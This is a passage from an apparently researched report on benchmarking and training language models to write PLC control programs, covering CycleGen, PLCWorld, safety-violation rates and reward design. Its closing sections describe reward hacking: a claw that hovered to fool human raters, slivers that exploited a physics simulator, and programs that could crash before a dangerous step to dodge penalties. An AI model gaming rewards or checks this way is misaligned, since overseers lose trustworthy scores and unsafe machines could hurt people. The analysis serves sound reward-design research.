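| Five programs, first that compiles | 79.94% | 9,740 |
| The same, with repairs | 81.69% | 11,922 |
| The same, chosen by tests (CycleGen) | 83.31% | 18,197 |

The tests added 1.62 points, less than a fifth of the total, and accounted for about a third of the tokens. The researchers developed CycleGen on the benchmark they used to evaluate it, so CycleGen may perform worse on new tasks.

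The tests are the weak point. In a pilot on 24 tasks, the researchers ran 138 of the model-written test sets on the reference programs. The predicted outputs were right for 83.88% of scans, but the reference programs fully passed only 75 of the 138 sets, so nearly half the sets would have failed a correct program. Ranking the drafts reduces this problem, because a correct program can still come first with an imperfect score. The sets that the reference programs fully passed caught 73% of the small faults that the researchers had planted.

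Increasing the number of drafts from five to eight used 38.8% more tokens and produced four fewer passes out of 2,408. The drop could be chance, but there was clearly no gain. Only 28 more groups contained a program that matched the reference, which suggests that a model tends to repeat its mistakes on a task. CycleGen's pass rate did not rise even with those extra matches.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this second problem. Let *a* be the chance that a draft is right and the check accepts it, and *s* the chance that the check accepts it at all. If the system submits a random accepted draft, its chance of being right after *N* independent drafts is

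```
(a / s) * (1 - (1 - s)^N)
```

As *N* grows, this approaches *a/s*, the share of accepted drafts that are right. If half of a model's drafts are right, and the tests accept all of these and 30% of the wrong ones, then *a* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.65.

| Drafts | At least one is right | The submitted one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 76.9% |

After five drafts, almost all the remaining errors come from the check. The formula only illustrates this limit, because CycleGen's drafts are not independent and its method of choosing among them is more elaborate than the formula assumes.

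With five drafts, CycleGen failed 402 times. In 327 of these cases, no draft was known to match the reference. In the other 75, a draft matched but CycleGen did not select it. Six of the 75 had changed the required inputs or outputs. The others included 21 where a faulty program passed more of the model's tests than the correct one, and 15 where the two passed equally many. In 13 of these ties, both programs gave identical outputs on the tests, so only new inputs could have separated them. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) found the same weakness in general-purpose code in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*. On one of their four benchmarks, the main limit was that model-written tests could not separate correct programs from faulty ones.

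### Sampling outputs for a training reward

A developer could use this kind of comparison as an execution reward, and the results favour checking every scan. The simulation has to run every scan anyway, so recording the outputs adds little work. Sampling makes more sense on a real controller with a slow connection.

A developer who does sample scans should vary the starting point. Suppose four of the eight programs in a GRPO group implement the shift register correctly and four make GPT-4o's mistake. If the reward always checks scans 5, 10 and 15, all eight get full marks and the model never learns the difference. If the developer draws a new starting point for each group, two groups in five will expose the fault, and in those only the correct programs earn the reward. Learning is slower but favors the correct programs. This fits a broader pattern reported in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta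 and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. Random errors mostly slow training, while wrong answers that reliably earn the reward can stall or ruin it if the model learns to produce them.

Training on a sampled reward wouldn't necessarily make a model worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Python tasks in two ways, once with the usual three or so tests per task and once with about a hundred different ones. The small test sets inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang audited had real bugs. But on new tasks the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat during training, so the model seems to have kept its old mistakes without learning to exploit gaps in the tests. These were short runs with small models,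 but they are a reason not to expect too much from stricter checking alone.

A similar approach has worked for Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a reward of 1 only if its answer had the right format and its circuit matched a reference after every tick of a simulated clock, over long runs of random inputs. The trained model scored 72.9% on one Verilog benchmark, 8.1 points above the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent for Structured Text.

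The all-or-nothing rule matters for brief faults because they would barely lower a reward based on the share of matching scans. With one wrong scan in a 1,000-scan test, the hypothetical robot arm program would still score 0.999.

### A mismatch is not the same as a hazard

The late light fails CycleBench just as the arm would, and so does a program that is safer than its reference. Suppose the reference were the faulty lift program from earlier, which never checks the grip. If a model added the missing sensor condition, its program would differ from the reference in exactly the scans where the part was loose, and rewarding the model for matching the reference would teach it to leave the condition out. The engineers' review makes such references less likely, but they checked each program against its written requirement, which might not mention the danger.

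Exact matching also penalises rounding differences, which can arise when two correct programs add the same decimal numbers in a different order. Only three of the 157 failures were of this kind, so they hardly affect the benchmark's figures. A training reward could allow a small tolerance for decimals and still require on/off outputs to match exactly.

A pass covers only the inputs in the scenarios. *Regression Verification for Programmable Logic Controller Software* (Beckert, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2015) used a model checker to prove that two versions of a PLC program give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. The method also allows for differences that engineers want or don't care about. It can raise false alarms over inputs that never occur, such as signals that put a crane in two places at once, unless someone specifies how the machine can move. Random inputs like those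 in the Verilog experiment would have the same problem.

CycleBench's inputs are also fixed in advance, so they don't depend on what the program does. If a program raises the lift too early, the next sensor readings are the same as if it had waited. Kim and colleagues' PLCWorld instead connects the program to a simulated plant, where raising the lift too early can leave the workpiece behind.

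## Programs that finish the task and still break safety rules: PLCWorld

PLCWorld, which Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, runs each Structured Text program against a simulated machine. The program's commands move the machine, and the machine's new state determines the next sensor readings. This goes further than CycleBench. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* acknowledges that passing CycleBench doesn't establish physical safety.

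The benchmark has 100 invented tasks, half about controlling movement and half about handling material. Kim and colleagues based them on control patterns in 2,201 files from real automation projects. Most tasks run under several conditions, such as different starting positions or response times, which gives 473 task-condition pairs.

### The loop between program and plant

Engineers call the machinery and the material in it the *plant*. PLCWorld repeats these calculations in every scan:

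```
(C[t+1], Y[t]) = Exec(C[t], X[t]; Δt)
P[t+1]         = F(P[t], Y[t], θ[t], Δt)
X[t+1]         = H(P[t+1], θ[t+1])
```

`X` stands for the sensor readings, `Y` for the program's commands, `C` for the values the program stores between scans and `P` for the state of the plant. `θ` covers outside conditions, such as when an operator presses start, and `Δt` is the length of a scan. `Exec` runs the program once on its stored values and the current readings. `F` then computes the plant's state one scan later under the new commands, and `H` computes the sensor readings from that state.

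The faulty lift program from earlier, which waits 500 milliseconds instead of checking the grip, shows why this matters.

| Time | Gripper that closes in 400 ms | Gripper that closes in 600 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts to close | Starts to close |
| 400 ms | Holds the part | Still closing |
| 500 ms | Lift starts to rise with the part | Lift starts to rise without the part |
| 600 ms | Part is on its way up | Gripper closes on air |

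The program's commands are the same in both columns, so a tester who looks only at the commands can't tell the runs apart. In PLCWorld, the part attaches to the gripper only if the gripper finishes closing while the part is in the right place. With the slow gripper, `P` still has the part at the bottom, and the program fails the task.

### Measuring success and safety separately

Kim and colleagues call one program running under one condition a *case*. They report three figures:

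- The *success rate* is the share of all cases in which the plant reaches its goal on time and in the required way.
- The *safety violation rate* is the share of cases that ran in which the program broke at least one of the task's safety rules, for example by ignoring an interlock.
- The *execution gap* covers only cases whose program passed a basic check of its format, inputs and outputs. It is the share of these in which the program failed the task, broke a safety rule or did both.

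Here are ten made-up cases:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Program fails the format check and never runs | 2 |
| Succeeds and breaks no rule | 3 |
| Succeeds but breaks a rule | 1 |
| Fails without breaking a rule | 2 |
| Fails and breaks a rule | 2 |

The success rate is (3 + 1) / 10, or 40%. Eight cases ran, so the safety violation rate is (1 + 2) / 8, or 37.5%. The execution gap is (1 + 2 + 2) / 8, or 62.5%.

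A program that completes its task but breaks a safety rule is a harmful output. Suppose a lift program checks that the gripper is holding the part but doesn't check the safety door. If somebody opens the door during the lift, the part still arrives on time. The run counts as both a success and a violation, and the violation remains recorded even if the door closes again.

### What six models achieved

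Six models each wrote three programs per task, each in a single answer, with no tools and no chance to revise. The six did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

An easy task involves one function, such as taking hold of a product. A medium task combines several functions in one job. In a hard task, independent jobs share equipment, for instance when assembly, inspection and rework all use one rotating table. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, 84.09% of medium cases and 24.51% of hard cases. The table shows its results for each kind of task:

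| Difficulty | Movement: success | Movement: violation | Material: success | Material: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.33% | 1.67% | 97.83% | 0.00% |
| Medium | 75.58% | 7.05% | 93.06% | 1.77% |
| Hard | 15.97% | 65.12% | 27.87% | 32.24% |

On hard movement tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in nearly two thirds of the cases that ran. Sharing equipment may not be the only reason, because hard movement tasks also have 128 inputs and outputs on average, compared with about 9 for easy ones.

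Most failures came from programs that got stuck rather than slow ones. Across all the models and methods in the study, 2,429 cases missed their deadline for completing the task. When the researchers doubled the overall time limit and reran the same programs, only 45 succeeded.

The appendix makes it possible to count the runs that succeeded and broke a rule at once:

| Model | Success rate | Execution gap | Successful runs | Successful runs that broke a rule |
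|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.65% | 37.33% | 889 | 16 (1.8%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.17% | 30.68% | 868 | 57 (6.6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.42% | 33.17% | 758 | 71 (9.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.19% | 49.50% | 698 | 42 (6.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.27% | 46.86% | 543 | 52 (9.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 2.18% | 87.67% | 31 | 4 (12.9%) |

In total, 242 of 3,787 successful runs (6.4%) broke a safety rule. If the reward had measured only task success, all 242 runs would have received the full score.

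This is a smaller problem for GPT-5.5 than for the others. Its programs broke a rule in 231 runs, but 215 of those runs also failed the task, so a reward for success would give those 215 no credit. However, they would score the same as harmless failures. For both Gemini models, about a third of the runs with a violation succeeded.

The other measures can mislead if read alone. GPT-4o's programs broke no safety rules on medium material tasks but succeeded in only about 1% of those cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a smaller execution gap than GPT-5.5, partly because fewer of its programs passed the format check (82% of cases, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5). GPT-5.5 succeeded without a violation in 61.5% of all cases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 57.2%.

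### No consistent gain from checking tools

The researchers also ran GPT-5.5 inside adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC. The violation rates below are calculated from the study's counts. The token figures come from separate runs on 18 of the tasks.

| Method | Success rate | Violation rate | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone (one run) | 61.10% | 19.2% | 11,500 |
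| LLM4PLC | 57.93% | 19.4% | 48,300 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.85% | 18.0% | 73,100 |
| AutoPLC | 63.00% | 15.6% | 31,000 |
| SemaPLC | 55.39% | 19.1% | 523,900 |

None of the differences in success rate from this single run of GPT-5.5 is statistically clear. The success rates of Agents4PLC and SemaPLC were 9.8 and 7.3 percentage points below the average of three such runs. AutoPLC has the best figures in the table, but 21 of its 298 successes broke a safety rule, compared with 10 of 289 for GPT-5.5 alone.

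These results are weak evidence of how well the original systems work. Kim and colleagues rebuilt Agents4PLC from Liu and colleagues' description because the code they had was missing some of its prompts. They ran LLM4PLC without human feedback and AutoPLC without a component that needs reference programs. They also limited the model checker to two minutes at a time, and it often ran out of time, including on 69 of the 100 tasks with Agents4PLC.

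Agents4PLC finished verifying its programs for 11 tasks, and these programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases with no safety violations. On another 14 tasks, the final program violated one of the properties it was checked against, yet these programs succeeded in 49 of 53 cases, also with no safety violations. Passing verification therefore made no visible difference. The most likely explanation for the high success rate in both groups is that the checker finished mainly on simple tasks.

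### A program and its properties with the same mistake

One of the verified programs could never finish its job. A gripper starts out holding a workpiece and must release it onto a receiver. One sensor turns on once the receiver has the workpiece. GPT-5.5 instead took this signal to mean that the receiver was ready. With descriptive names in place of the signal numbers, the central condition amounts to this:

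```
OpenGripper := PartReceived;
```

The model had also written the properties for the checker, and they contained the same misreading. One of them was roughly:

```
G (OpenGripper -> PartReceived)
```

The program satisfies this property, so the checker approved it. The checker had no description of the plant and let every sensor take any value at any time, so `PartReceived` could turn true while the gripper was still holding the workpiece, which can't happen on the machine. In PLCWorld, the gripper waited for `PartReceived` to turn true before letting go, but that couldn't happen until the gripper let go, so nothing moved for all 1,600 scans.

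The program failed in this way under all three of its conditions, and these were the only failures among the 40 verified cases. It broke no safety rule, because a gripper that never opens is harmless here, but the same mistake about a press's guard could injure someone. Agents4PLC wrote the properties without seeing the code, so separating the two tasks did not prevent the shared mistake. An engineer who knew the sensor would probably have caught it.

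### How far to trust the simulator

Four practitioners, each with at least five years' experience, reviewed all 100 task descriptions, and the researchers revised 18 of them. One revision closed a gap in a safety rule. The rule prohibited movement before the program accepted a request but did not clearly cover switching on a motor axis already at its target position.

Kim and colleagues then tested the scoring. They wrote 542 faulty programs, each designed to break a particular requirement, and the scoring system caught every one under at least one condition. Their reference programs succeeded without a violation in all 473 cases. Another 72 programs that solved the tasks in different ways also succeeded without a violation in all 378 runs, which suggests that the benchmark doesn't require one particular solution. They also ran 1,205 of the models' programs with a second, independent implementation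 of Structured Text, and the results for success and safety were the same in all 5,570 cases.

These checks are thorough, but they all use the same simulated plant. Nobody has compared its responses with measurements from physical equipment, and outsiders can't check how well the tasks reflect real factories because the source files are confidential. The simulator also leaves out contact forces and deformation, so it probably can't show a part slipping from a weak grip. The faulty programs show that the scoring enforces the rules the researchers wrote, but those rules may not cover every danger.

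The models also worked under unusually strict conditions. A developer would normally let a model test and revise its program, but even the four workflows received no feedback from the simulated plant. An agent that could run PLCWorld while it worked would probably get better results.

### A simulated plant as a training reward

No published training run appears to have used a simulated plant to reward a model for writing PLC programs. The closest precedent involves PID controllers, which adjust something like a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target. Each has three settings, called gains, and badly chosen gains can make the process swing out of control. Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, used GRPO to train a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to choose the gains. The reward was:

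```
-1                    invalid or unsafe
-0.5 + (Q + 1) / 4    safe, but misses the performance targets
 0.5 + (Q + 1) / 4    safe, and meets the targets
```

`Q` is a quality score between −1 and 1. An unsafe controller always gets −1, however good the rest of its performance. After supervised training, the model's first suggestion worked for 86.5% of the simulated processes. Training with this reward raised that share to 94.0%. The safety check included a mathematical test of stability as well as a simulated run. But the processes were simple equations, and the researchers did not test the model on a real plant.

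The same reward would work for the lift. Suppose a model writes eight programs. Three lift the part safely, three lift it even when a safety door is open, and two never move it. The table sets `Q` to 0 for the safe programs.

| Programs | Reward for success alone | Advantage | Reward with a safety gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that lift safely | 1 | +0.58 | 0.75 | +1.19 |
| 3 that ignore the door | 1 | +0.58 | −1 | −1.11 |
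| 2 that never move | 0 | −1.73 | −0.25 | −0.12 |

Rewarding success alone encourages programs that ignore the door as much as it encourages safe ones, while the gate discourages the unsafe programs. But the gate has a weakness early in training, when the model may not yet write any program that is both safe and successful. If four programs ignored the door and four never moved anything, the idle ones would get an advantage of +1, and the model would learn to write programs that do nothing. Shou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by starting with a model that already succeeded most of the time.

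Partial credit can help a weaker model get started. *OceanCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write ocean engineering simulations, gives a small reward to programs that pass the code checks but fail a later stage. But programs can earn partial credit without completing the task. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) included feedback from a robot simulator in the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, none of the model's programs for 80 robot tasks ran successfully in the simulator. After training, 41 did, but only 14 of those completed the task. The simulator reported physically impossible actions, but the reward apparently did not check whether the robot had done what the user asked.

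### What a model could exploit

A model can learn to exploit anything a simulator gets wrong. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a language model wrote programs that designed solar panels, and a physics simulator scored the designs. The highest-scoring early designs had panels floating in mid-air. After the researchers required every panel to connect to the ground, the search found slivers less than a millimetre wide that the simulator did not treat as solid, so light passed through them. The search did not train the model, but a training reward would create the same incentive.

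PLCWorld has several weaknesses of this kind. One task description gives the gripper's closing time as 0.10 to 0.20 seconds, so a program could wait 0.25 seconds without ever reading the sensor and still succeed under every condition. That might be acceptable on a machine that always stays within that range, but a worn gripper that took 0.3 seconds would cause the original fault again. A developer could discourage such programs by sometimes simulating a gripper that closes more slowly than described or never closes.

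Crashes could be another loophole. PLCWorld counts a program that stops with an error as a failure, but records a safety violation only if one happened before the crash. If a developer using the gated reward treated a crash with no recorded violation as safe, the program would get −0.25, while one that kept running and broke a rule would get −1. The model could then learn to write programs that crash before the dangerous step. Shou and colleagues' reward gives −1 to invalid answers as well, and crashes should get the same.

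Dangers that a simulator leaves out are harder to fix. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes controllers for a walking robot that were trained in simulators learned from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which contained a fall. In the simulators that used a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, but the same controllers fell in all 80 physics tests. People wrote PLCWorld's plant models by hand, so their gaps would be different, but a model still can't learn to avoid dropping a part in a simulator where parts never slip.

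PLCWorld can replay its runs in 3D, so a developer might ask people to judge the replays instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known 2017 experiment that shows the risk. People watched clips of a simulated robot claw and chose the ones in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. PLCWorld's rules are safer on this point because they use the recorded state of the part rather than its appearance.

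A developer would also need many more tasks. SmartCoder-R1's reinforcement learning used 1,200, and training on PLCWorld's 100 would make them unreliable as a test. Each new task needs its own simulated machine, safety rules and operating conditions.
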